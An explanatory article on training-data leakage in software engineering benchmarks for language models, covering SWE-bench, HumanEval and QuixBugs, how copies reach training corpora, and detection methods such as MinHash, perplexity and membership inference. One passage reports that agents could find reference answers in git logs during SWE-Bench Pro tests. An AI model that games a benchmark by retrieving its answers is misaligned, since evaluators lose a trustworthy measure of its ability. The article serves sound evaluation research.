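# Leaked samples in software engineering benchmarks for language models, and the use of cleaned versions

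## What do these benchmarks measure, and what counts as a leak?

A software engineering benchmark for language models is a fixed set of programming tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to several models, run each answer against tests and compare the scores. Language models learn from very large amounts of text and code, much of it from public websites such as GitHub, where programmers store and discuss their projects. Many benchmark tasks come from the same websites. A task or its answer can therefore be in the training data of the model being tested, which researchers call data leakage or contamination. A correct answer may then reflect recall instead of programming skill.

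### One task from bug report to score

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes SWE-bench as the most popular benchmark for automated issue solving. An issue is a bug report or a feature request. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) built the benchmark's 2,294 tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects.

One of these tasks, `django__django-11451`, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Aymeric Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported that Django's login function queries the database even when the caller supplies no username, and then runs an expensive password routine for nothing. The report also proposed a remedy:

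```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

Django's ticket log links the report to pull request 11451, a set of code changes that the project accepted as the fix. Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request into a test patch, which has the changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path, and a gold patch, which has the rest and is the human-written reference answer. The gold patch for the Django task is the two lines above, compared with a SWE-bench average of 32.8 edited lines.

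A sample consists of the issue text, a snapshot of the project before the fix, the gold patch and the tests. The model receives only the issue text and the snapshot, and must produce its own patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the gold patch is applied. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library, in which a function crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` and the test checks that it now returns that expression. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they catch a patch that fixes the issue but breaks something else. Jimenez and colleagues kept a pull request only if the project had merged it, it resolved an issue and changed test files, and at least one test went from fail to pass. This left 2,294 of 93,139 pull requests.

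A system resolves a task if its patch passes every test of both kinds, and its resolution rate is the share of tasks it resolves. Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, resolved 1.96%. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

Models can give a different answer on each attempt, so many papers report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts passes all tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate n programs for a task, count the c programs that pass, and compute

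pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. They then average over all tasks. Suppose a model writes five patches for the Django task and one passes. Then pass@1 is 1/5, and pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 1/5)² gives 0.36, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. With one attempt per task, pass@1 and the resolution rate are the same number.

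### The benchmarks that recur

Eight benchmarks appear repeatedly in the literature on leakage. The counts for QuixBugs, Defects4J and BigCloneBench come from *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025), a study of 83 software engineering benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Write a Python function from a description | 164 hand-written problems with 7.7 tests each on average |
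| APPS | Write a program that solves a coding problem | 10,000 problems from coding websites, half for training and half for testing |
| QuixBugs | Repair a bug | 40 classic algorithms, each with a bug on a single line |
| Defects4J | Repair a bug | 483 faults from Java programs (version 2.0) |
| BigCloneBench | Decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing | 912 samples from a collection of open-source Java systems |
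| SWE-bench | Resolve an issue in a large project | 2,294 tasks from 12 Python repositories |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve an issue in a large project | 500 SWE-bench tasks that passed a review by software developers |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make longer changes, often across several files | 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public, 858 held out, 276 from private commercial code |

Concern about leakage shaped some of these designs. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their model had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a website that supplied some of the problems in APPS. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) took their public and held-out tasks from projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms.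 They expect companies to keep such code out of commercial training data for legal reasons. This protection depends on companies behaving as expected, since anyone can still download the code. Their commercial tasks are better protected because the code is private.

### Two conditions for leakage

Zhou and colleagues define leakage as either exact or semantic overlap between the benchmark, E, and the data used to build the model, T. Exact leakage occurs if the two sets share at least one item, E ∩ T ≠ ∅. Semantic leakage occurs if f(e, t) = 1 for some item e in E and some item t in T, where f returns 1 if two items are equivalent in meaning and 0 otherwise.

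The difficult part is f. Zhou and colleagues relied on human annotators, who counted two pieces of code as equivalent if they achieved the same thing despite differences such as renamed variables or minor additions, but not if they addressed similar tasks for different purposes. Similar wording is a poor guide to equivalence. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "return true if string is float" and "return true if string is verb", two instructions that differ by one word but require programs with almost nothing in common. Conversely, programs with different text can be equivalent, since renaming a variable doesn't change how a program behaves.

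A single leaked sample satisfies the definition, so researchers also report a leakage ratio, the number of leaked samples divided by the total number of samples in the benchmark. T is specific to each model, so the Django task can be leaked for a recent model and clean for one whose training cutoff (the date after which no data entered its training set) came before Augustin's report.

### How samples reach a model

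The simplest kind of leak is a copy of the benchmark in the training data. Zhou and colleagues found a clone of QuixBugs among the GitHub repositories used to train StarCoder, an open model whose training data are public. HumanEval's problems were written by hand, but they have also spread on GitHub, where Matton and colleagues found every prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99. They also describe a less visible kind of leak, which can happen when outsiders test a model through its public interface. The benchmark's prompts reach the provider as ordinary user traffic, and the provider may later train on a selection of that traffic.

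Training data can also contain the project a sample came from, even if it contains no copy of the benchmark. StarCoder's training data included six of the source projects behind BugsInPy, a collection of Python bugs. Leaked APPS problems came largely from repositories of solutions to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its tasks come from the history of public projects. A later copy of Django's code, for example, will normally include the fix for a Django task.

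Synthetic data is a third route for leaks. Developers often train a model on exercises and answers generated by another model, and some of these may derive from a benchmark. Matton and colleagues found that many prompts in one such collection, evol-instruct, were equivalent in meaning to HumanEval prompts. Adding evol-instruct to the fine-tuning data (the smaller set used in a later stage of training) of the model Command R raised its HumanEval score by 9%. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems that Matton and colleagues had commissioned, did not change. Leakage would explain this pattern, but Matton and colleagues note that the number of short, interview-style exercises is limited, so a collection of 110,000 prompts may cover most of them without drawing on HumanEval. LBPP is also harder, so a small gain in skill might not show there.

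Matton and colleagues also count selecting a model by its benchmark score as contamination, although it meets neither of the two formal conditions. Developers who choose between versions of a model by HumanEval score will tend to pick one that happens to suit HumanEval, even if no HumanEval sample was in the training data.

Sometimes the task description contains the answer. SWE-bench builds its descriptions from the title and body of an issue, so a model that attempts the Django task receives Augustin's two-line fix along with the problem. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) call this solution leakage in *SWE-Bench+*. They examined 251 patches from SWE-agent, running on GPT-4, that had passed all tests. For 82 of them (32.67%), the solution was in the issue text or the comments below it. The share may be lower for systems that receive only the issue text, since SWE-bench keeps comments in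 a separate field. Jimenez and colleagues did not use that field in their experiments.

The test environment can also contain the answer. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific AI model, mentions a change to the SWE-Bench Pro environment that stops agents from finding the reference answer in the git logs, the record of a project's past changes. In all these cases the model gets the answer during the test, so the sample is not leaked in the formal sense, and filtering the training data would not help.

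### Exposure, memorisation and a higher score

Exposure means the sample was in the training data. Memorisation means the model can reproduce the sample. A raised score means the model solves more tasks than it would have without the exposure. Exposure does not guarantee memorisation, and memorisation does not guarantee a raised score.

StarCoder-7B was exposed to leaked APPS test problems but did not fully memorise them. Its pass@1 was only 4.4% on the problems that Zhou and colleagues had confirmed as leaked. They suggest the problems are too complex for the model to memorise completely.

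The Django task is a case of memorisation. OpenAI used an automated probe to give GPT-5.2 the task's identifier and part of its title, and to ask for the fix from memory. GPT-5.2 returned the same two lines as the gold patch. The lines include a condition on the password, but the title mentions only the username, which suggests that GPT-5.2 recalled the fix. The result doesn't show where GPT-5.2 learned the lines, because they appear in Augustin's report, in Django's code and in the benchmark.

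It is also unclear whether the recalled patch would have passed. The gold patch puts the check after a step that looks for the username under an alternative field name, which websites use when people log in with, for example, an e-mail address. GPT-5.2's patch, which it labelled approximate, puts the check before that step, where it would reject those users. A model with no memory of the task could copy the fix from the issue text, so earlier exposure to the task would add little or nothing to such a model's score.

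Exposure can also help without any recall of the patch. The tests for another task, `django__django-14725`, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the point that such a parameter may have been added around Django 4.1, which OpenAI traces to Django's release notes. OpenAI cites the task in connection with 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved and that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

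In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues checked whether scores were inflated by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year. Given the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the earlier tasks and 4.23% of the later ones. Most other models showed similarly small differences. GPT-4, tested on only a quarter of the tasks, resolved 1.96% of the earlier ones and none of the later ones. They concluded that models were unlikely to "cheat" by reproducing a newer version of the code. With so few solved tasks, though, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, and the models were far weaker than those of 2026.

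### Leaked samples and broken samples

A sample is leaked only in relation to a particular model, whereas a broken sample has a fault that affects every model, usually tests that do not match its description.

Flawed tests can distort scores even without a leak. Some are too strict and lower scores by rejecting valid solutions. In `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so many valid solutions fail. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks, but this one remained. Tests can also be too weak, which raises scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from seaborn, a plotting library, in which a curve-fitting function mishandled missing values. The test covers only the case where both coordinates are missing, and an incorrect patch from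 the system IBM SWE-1.0 passed.

These faults are easy to confuse with leakage, partly because researchers often report them together. Besides the 82 patches with a solution in the text, Aleithan and colleagues found 78 that had passed because of weak tests. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), summarising this and a related study, reports that resolution rates drop by more than half once researchers filter out both problems. That drop does not measure leakage from training data. Aleithan and colleagues treat training data as a separate risk, noting that over 94% of SWE-bench issues predate the training cutoffs of the models they studied. The models could therefore have seen those issues in training, but the dates do not show that they did.

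A leak can help a model more when the sample is also broken. For example, if a test depends on a name that the description omits, a model that saw the name in training has an advantage over one that did not. OpenAI found evidence that models with prior exposure succeed more often for this reason.

### What researchers compare

How much a leak matters depends on what a paper compares, and many papers compare one model with another. According to Matton and colleagues, every major announcement of a model with advanced coding ability in 2023 and 2024 reported results on HumanEval, MBPP (a similar set of basic Python problems) or both. If all the models gained equally from the same leaked samples, their ranking could still be right even though every score was too high. The ranking becomes doubtful if some models saw more of the leaked samples than others, or gained more from them.

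Other papers compare a tool built on a language model with conventional program analysis, which finds or repairs faults without learning from training data. Zhou and colleagues consider this comparison unfair when samples have leaked, because only the model can benefit from the leak. That imbalance remains even if all the models have had equal exposure to the leaked samples.

A third type of paper compares a new system with an older one and credits the improvement to the new design, but the new system often runs on a newer model. Aleithan and colleagues list training cutoffs of September 2021 for the version of GPT-3.5 they used, April 2023 for GPT-4 and October 2023 for GPT-4o. A bug fix from 2022 could therefore be in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o but not GPT-3.5, and part of the apparent improvement in design could come from that difference. The problem is smaller if both systems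 use the same model. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, OpenAI cites results for GPT-4 that range from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold, the software through which a model searches files and edits code. Since the model is GPT-4 in each case, exposure in training can hardly account for most of that gap.

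## How many benchmark samples are in a known training corpus?

To count leaked samples directly, researchers have to search a model's training data, which most developers keep secret. Zhou and colleagues therefore built their study of 83 benchmarks around StarCoder, whose training data are public. They found few or no leaked samples in most benchmarks but many in a handful. Other researchers have since reported both lower and far higher figures for some of the same benchmarks, mainly because they searched different data or defined a match differently.

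### The corpus and the benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues began the study in April 2024 by comparing language models for code. They wanted a capable model with public training data, which ruled out GPT-4 and also models such as Llama 3, whose developers released the model but not the data. StarCoder and StarCoder2 scored highest among the remaining models. The researchers chose StarCoder, the older of the two, because other developers had already built on it. WizardCoder, OctoPack and PanGu-Coder2, for example, are StarCoder models with further training. Searching the training data for benchmark samples required so much manual checking that repeating it for a second model was not feasible.

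StarCoder's training data come from The Stack, a collection of code from public GitHub repositories covering 2015 to 2022. It contains only code under permissive licences, which allow reuse with few conditions, so in principle it excludes copyleft projects like those behind SWE-Bench Pro. Zhou and colleagues searched the 12 million Python files, 20 million Java files and 14 million C and C++ files that StarCoder had trained on.

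The 83 benchmarks come mainly from a survey of 395 papers on language models in software engineering. The total counts each variant separately, so CodeEditorBench, a collection of code-editing tasks, appears 12 times, once for each combination of three languages and four kinds of task. Python accounts for 36 of the benchmarks, Java for 27, and C or C++ for 20, and together they contain about 109,000 samples. Comparing every sample with every corpus file in the same language requires about 1.7 trillion comparisons, so an automatic filter picked out likely duplicates and people checked only those.

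### From word pairs to confirmed duplicates

The filter breaks each text into overlapping pairs of neighbouring words. It then measures the overlap between two texts by their Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct word pairs they share divided by the number of distinct word pairs in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Consider two functions that add up a list of prices:

```python
def total(prices):
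    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

```python
def add_up(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result += p
    return result
```

Ignoring punctuation, we count 11 distinct word pairs in each function, such as "for p" and "return result". The new name replaces "def total" and "total prices" with "def add_up" and "add_up prices". The functions share the other 9 pairs and have 13 distinct pairs in total, so J = 9/13, or about 0.69. The study's threshold was 0.7, so the filter would miss this duplicate.

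If the last line of the first function were `return p` instead, the function would return the last price rather than the sum, but only one word pair would change. The similarity to the original would be 10/12, or about 0.83, so the filter would flag the two functions even though they do different things. In longer texts, a single change usually lowers the similarity less because it affects a smaller share of the pairs.

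Calculating J for 1.7 trillion combinations would take too long, so the filter estimates it with MinHash. A hash function turns each word pair into a number that looks random, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number for each text. The smallest numbers from many hash functions form a short list, the text's signature. For any one hash function, each word pair in A ∪ B is equally likely to produce the smallest number. The two texts get the same smallest number if the word pair that produces it occurs in both, which happens with probability J. The share of positions at which two signatures agree therefore estimates J.

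Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids comparing every signature with every other. It cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and groups texts that have an identical band. Two texts become candidates if they share at least one band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

With 20 bands of five numbers, for example, two texts with a similarity of 0.7 have a 97% chance of becoming candidates, compared with 5% for a similarity of 0.3. The filter then calculates the Jaccard similarity only for the candidates and flags those above the threshold.

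Zhou and colleagues preferred this method to exact matching, which misses copies with small changes. They also considered tools that detect duplicate code, but many need suitable training examples and handle only code, whereas SWE-bench samples also contain ordinary text.

Eight annotators, all with at least four years of programming experience, then checked the flagged pairs. Two of them independently labelled each pair as unrelated, related but not duplicates, equivalent in meaning, or exact copies. A third annotator settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.94 for the four labels and 0.96 for duplicate versus non-duplicate.

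The annotators confirmed 1,950 of the 6,691 flagged pairs as duplicates, which is 29%, although Zhou and colleagues report 28%. The filter's accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks. All 84 flagged pairs for QuixBugs were duplicates, compared with 221 of 2,175 for SWE-bench and none of 1,330 for the Java part of CodeReview, a set of code-review tasks. Counting every flagged pair as a duplicate would have greatly overstated leakage in some benchmarks. Manual checking removes these false matches but cannot find duplicates that the filter missed.

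### Low averages and a few heavily leaked benchmarks

The average leakage ratio was 4.8% for the Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. The ratio varied far more between individual benchmarks than between these averages.

| Benchmark | Flagged pairs | Confirmed pairs | Leaked samples | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 84 | 84 | 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | 667 | 513 | 508 | 55.7% |
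| BugsInPy | 322 | 56 | 55 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 59 | 53 | 53 | 10.6% |
| SWE-bench | 2,175 | 221 | 220 | 8.7% |
| HumanEval | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Defects4J | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.41% |
| MBPP | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.4% |

The averages give every benchmark the same weight, so the 40 samples of QuixBugs count as much as the 10,000 of APPS. QuixBugs accounts for more than half of the Python average, which would be about 2.0% without it. BigCloneBench accounts for three quarters of the Java average, which would otherwise be 0.7%. Pooling the samples gives 606 leaked out of about 46,000 in Python (1.3%), 816 out of 42,000 in Java (1.9%) and 108 out of 21,000 in C and C++ (0.5%). The pooled Python figure counts some tasks twice because it includes both SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified.

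Zhou and colleagues found an average leakage ratio of 12.5% across nine program repair benchmarks, and they advise particular caution with this kind of task. Without QuixBugs, the average for the other eight is 1.5%, and most of that comes from BugsInPy. The evidence that repair benchmarks are especially prone to leakage therefore comes largely from two of them. For code generation, the average was 0.62%, and 26 of the 33 benchmarks had no confirmed leaks.

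Zhou and colleagues report that 108 of the 10,000 samples in APPS leaked, but they give the ratio as 10.8% instead of 1.08%. The correct ratio is most likely 1.08%, because 10.8% would mean either that they searched only 1,000 problems or that 1,080 leaked. The first is unlikely because the sizes of the Python benchmarks add up to the stated total of 46,000 only if APPS contributes all 10,000. The second is impossible because they confirmed only 193 duplicate pairs. A ratio of 1.08% would take APPS off the list of the ten most leaked benchmarks and lower the Python average to 4.5%, or 1.8% without QuixBugs.

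### Where the copies came from

Zhou and colleagues traced the confirmed duplicates to the repositories that contained them and identified four causes. The simplest is that the corpus includes a copy of the benchmark itself. The ratio of 100% comes from one such copy, the repository `PatrickShaw/QuixBugs`.

Another cause is overlap with a benchmark's source projects. Of BigCloneBench's 508 leaked samples, 504 matched files in one repository, `cragkhit/elasticsearch`. Zhou and colleagues think BigCloneBench's source collection included Elasticsearch, a search engine, but they could not confirm it because the download link had expired. The matches are also weak evidence that the benchmark's answers leaked, because a repository can contain two pieces of code without any judgement on whether they do the same thing.

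The repository with the second-highest number of duplicates, `sgholamian/log-aware-clone-detection`, accounts for 229 pairs. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss it. The number is close to the 234 confirmed pairs in the two versions of LogBench, a benchmark for writing log statements, so this repository is probably the source of most of them.

Coding websites are the third cause, with copies spread over many small repositories. Of the 20 repositories with the most duplicates, 8 have some form of "LeetCode" in their names, and Zhou and colleagues found 36 such repositories for APPS alone. Coding websites also explain the ratios between 7% and 11% for four variants of CodeEditorBench.

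For SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified, they blame GitHub issues in the training data. This explanation is less convincing, because they describe a search of source files, and a Python file is more likely to contain a project's code than a discussion of its bugs. If the matches are in the code, StarCoder may have seen only the version from before the fix. A two-line fix leaves a file almost unchanged, so a file with the bug but not the gold patch could still count as a duplicate. The 10.6% ratio for SWE-bench Verified may therefore overstate how many answers were in the files they searched. It could also be too low, because the filter misses many copies.

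### Short functions inside long files

Jaccard similarity compares whole texts, so it can miss a short solution inside a long file. Suppose a file with 1,000 distinct word pairs contains an exact copy of the `total` function, which has 11. The similarity is then 11/1,000, or about 0.01, far below the threshold. HumanEval and MBPP consist almost entirely of short functions, so their low ratios are weak evidence that their solutions were absent from the corpus.

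Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, had avoided this problem by searching within files. They slid a window the length of each reference solution through the Python part of The Stack, one character at a time, and counted how many edits would turn the text in the window into the solution. They kept the 500 closest matches for each problem and used Dolos, a tool that detects plagiarism in student programs, to compare these with the solution again. Dolos compares the structure of programs, so it still recognises a copy with different variable names. Running Dolos on the whole corpus was impractical. They estimated that searching the Python files for MBPP alone would take 520,000 hours of processor time.

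They counted a solution as seen if either comparison gave a perfect score of 100. By this test, 18.9% of HumanEval solutions and 20.8% of MBPP solutions were in The Stack, compared with 1.8% and 0.4% in the later study by Zhou and colleagues. The developers of The Stack had already tried to remove text matching both benchmarks, so both pairs of figures are for what remained after filtering.

Riddell and colleagues acknowledge that the higher figures include some false matches. One MBPP problem asks for the number of positive values in a list. Its solution got a perfect score against a function that counts values of zero or less, because the two have the same structure. Riddell and colleagues had no annotators check their matches, whereas Zhou and colleagues had people check every flagged pair.

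Some true matches are also coincidences. Riddell and colleagues found 12.2% of HumanEval solutions in the Pile, an older collection of text and code. The Pile dates from 2020 and HumanEval was published in 2021, so these solutions cannot have been copied from the benchmark. Either other programmers had independently written the same few lines, or the match was false. An independent solution that does the same thing still meets the definition of semantic leakage. A model can learn from it, and removing copies of the benchmark from the training data would not remove it.

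The evidence on Defects4J is also mixed. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Lee and colleagues that found a significant overlap with The Stack, but Zhou and colleagues confirmed only 2 leaked samples out of 483 in that corpus. *Quantifying Memorization Advantage in Code LLMs* reports unexpectedly weak signs of memorisation on Defects4J in eight open models, including StarCoder. This fits the low count but does not rule out a larger overlap, since a model can be trained on a sample without memorising it.

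Hernández López and colleagues compared CodeSearchNet, a collection of about 6.4 million pieces of code used to train older models such as CodeBERT, with five datasets that researchers use for specific tasks. They measured the overlap in names and fixed values, again with Jaccard similarity, and found substantial duplication in three of the five. Leakage through shared GitHub code was therefore a problem before models like StarCoder appeared.

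### Which models the ratios describe

Zhou and colleagues argue that their findings extend to models built on StarCoder, although their ratios directly describe only StarCoder's training data. This is right for the leaked samples, because a model that starts from StarCoder has been exposed to all of that data. But samples that are clean for StarCoder may not be clean for a later model, because developers add new data in later training that can contain them. The synthetic exercises that Matton and colleagues linked to HumanEval are an example of such data.

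Zhou and colleagues also expect similar leakage in DeepSeek-Coder, whose developers collected GitHub data in a similar way but up to February 2023. This is a reasonable guess for popular repositories, but nobody can check it sample by sample without the training data. The ratios are a poor guide to leakage in models from 2025 and 2026. The Stack ends in 2022, so a benchmark built from later code would get a ratio of zero even if every newer model had trained on it. Fixes for older SWE-bench tasks have also had several more years to spread.

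LessLeak-Bench, the cleaned collection that Zhou and colleagues published, leaves out only the leaks they confirmed, so it still contains the leaked samples that their search missed. A researcher who uses it with a newer model still needs to check that model's training data, if they are public.

### Searches of newer corpora

Two later groups searched newer data, with very different results. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index that can find any string of characters in 46 terabytes of text. The index covers the Pile, a filtered web collection called DCLM-baseline, and three snapshots of the public web from early 2025. They took overlapping 50-character strings from each benchmark question and checked how many occurred in the text. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred there.

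The code benchmarks were almost clean by this measure. In the snapshots with reported results, the highest rates were 1.4% for MBPP, 0.61% for HumanEval, 0.2% (one task) for a 500-task version of SWE-bench, and zero for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. In contrast, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were dirty in DCLM-baseline.

These low rates may understate the leakage. Xu and colleagues searched for the questions, not the reference solutions, and a change in wording or even capitalization is enough to hide a match. They found no HumanEval questions in the Pile, but Riddell and colleagues had matched 12.2% of the solutions to code in it. Most of the text Xu and colleagues searched also comes from ordinary web pages, while fixes for SWE-bench tasks are mainly in code repositories.

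Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched by meaning instead. They examined the public training data of Olmo 3, a recent model, taking a random 1% of the data from its main training stage and all the data from later stages. A separate model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They retrieved the closest matches for each benchmark problem and used a language model to judge whether the matches were duplicates. This method found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces.

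One MBPP problem, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The reference solution keeps a list of items still to process, while the training example calls itself on each inner list. The two programs share little text but solve the same problem. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether standard filters would catch such pairs. A combination of MinHash and a search for shared runs of 13 words removed none of the MBPP pairs and 0.09% of the Codeforces pairs. All the filters they tried, taken together, removed only 0.57% of the MBPP pairs and 10.87% of the Codeforces pairs. Their MinHash threshold was 0.8, which requires more similarity for a match than the 0.7 used by Zhou and colleagues, but a slightly lower threshold would probably still miss most of the pairs.

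Their definition of a duplicate is also much broader, since it includes training examples that pose a more general problem or supply the main idea needed for the benchmark problem. The annotators in the StarCoder study would have labelled some of these pairs as related but not duplicates. The figures also depend on how many matches the judge examines. Only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems had a duplicate as their single closest match, but the share rose to 75.9% when the judge examined the 100 closest matches in each of five datasets.

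With so many attempts per problem, even a small error rate could produce a false duplicate for most problems. In a check against 190 pairs labelled by hand, the judge marked up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model review the pairs the judge accepted, but they do not report how many errors remained. The MBPP result is more reliable than the Codeforces result, because about 40% of the close matches they sampled for MBPP were duplicates, far more than a 5.5% error rate could explain. It is also less surprising, since any large collection of code will contain many functions as basic as those in MBPP.

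The figures for HumanEval and MBPP show how much the method matters:

| Study | Data searched | What counts as a match | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The Stack (StarCoder's part) | Similar file, confirmed by annotators | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Stack (Python) | Solution with the same text or structure | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile (GitHub part) | Solution with the same text or structure | 12.2% | 3.6% |
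| Xu and colleagues | The Pile | Question with at least 80% of its strings present | 0% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Web snapshot, early 2025 | Question with at least 80% of its strings present | 0.61% | 1.4% |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3 training data (partial) | Example that teaches the solution | Not searched | 100% |

Neither of the newer searches covered QuixBugs, BugsInPy or Defects4J, and neither looked for SWE-bench's gold patches in code repositories. Searches of newer models' training corpora therefore offer the least evidence about the most widely used bug-fixing benchmarks. Other researchers look for signs of leakage in a model's behaviour instead. *SrDetection* (2026) tested 15 code models this way and reports leakage patterns that earlier searches for overlapping text had not shown.

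## Can leaks be found when the training data are secret?

When a model's training data are secret, outsiders have to infer leaks from other evidence. Some methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to a sample. Others test what the model can recall about a project or a fix. Still others check whether the fix was in public code before the training cutoff. Depending on the method, a positive result can be evidence of memorisation, exposure, or only familiarity with the project.

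### Perplexity and other membership tests

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a given text. If the model assigns the probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens of the text, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

Training raises the probability a model gives to its training text, so leaked samples should have lower perplexity than similar clean ones. Perplexity falls as probability rises. It is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of 1/2.

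Zhou and colleagues tested this idea on 1,300 samples, half of which they had confirmed as leaked for StarCoder. They ranked the samples by perplexity and classified those with the lowest values as leaked, using cutoffs from 100 to 1,000 samples. In most cases, only 40% to 50% of the selected samples had leaked, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. The results were similar for StarCoder models of three sizes. Among samples with a perplexity above 10, leaked samples clearly outnumbered clean ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

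One reason is that perplexity also depends on how predictable a text is. Routine code can have a low perplexity even if the model has never seen it, while a leaked sample full of unusual names can have a high one. The test was also hard because the clean samples appear to come from pairs that the automatic filter had flagged but the annotators had rejected, so StarCoder had probably trained on files that resembled them.

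Membership inference tests try to determine whether a text was in a model's training set. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them on six bug-fixing benchmarks. The simplest uses the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The second adjusts the loss for how easily the text compresses, and the third compares it with another model's loss. The fourth, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens.

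They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen leaked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the results for the four tests were close to 0.5. A patch is often too small to affect the score. For example, the gold patch for one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, replaces `1` with `right` on one line, and the tests gave almost the same score to the code before and after the change.

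The same tests were much better at detecting whole repositories. For the projects behind SWE-bench Verified, comparing StarCoder2 with another model gave an AUC of 0.96. A repository contains thousands of lines that can provide evidence, but a model trained on Django may not have seen a particular fix. All four tests need token probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models.

### What further training hides

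Membership tests can also stop working after a model is trained further. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They added half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, along with answers from a stronger model, to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Then they tested whether ten detection methods could tell these questions from the other half.

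Several methods detected leaks at first. The loss had an average AUC of 0.75, and LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model, reached 0.89. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favours the better ones. Although this stage used only clean questions, the AUC fell to 0.61 for the loss and 0.80 for LiRA. After a longer run of 156 steps, the methods that need no reference model were close to chance.

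The model still benefited from the leaked questions, with an average score of 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had the same two stages of training without the leak. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker evidence of the leak mainly to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits the influence of unusual answers on each update. Clipping made the probabilities for leaked and clean questions more alike. When they removed it, the AUC for detecting leaks from the model's loss fell by only about 0.02.

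In a second experiment, the researchers leaked the questions into models that could already reason, as the last step of training. The average score of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost every detection method performed near chance. The training had also made the models more confident on similar questions they had not seen, so confidence no longer distinguished leaked questions from unseen ones.

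The exact figures may not apply to software engineering benchmarks, because none of the six benchmarks tests programming and a deliberate leak during fine-tuning differs from a bug fix somewhere in a huge collection of code. Still, the figures show that a negative result from these methods is poor evidence that a reasoning model was not trained on leaked samples.

### Naming the file without seeing the project

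In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name the file that needed to be changed to fix a bug. The models were given only the repository's name and the issue text, without access to the project. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the gold patch.

The best model was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. No model exceeded 53% on a comparison set of early issues from pandas and PyTorch, two popular Python projects that are not in SWE-bench but are very likely to be in training data.

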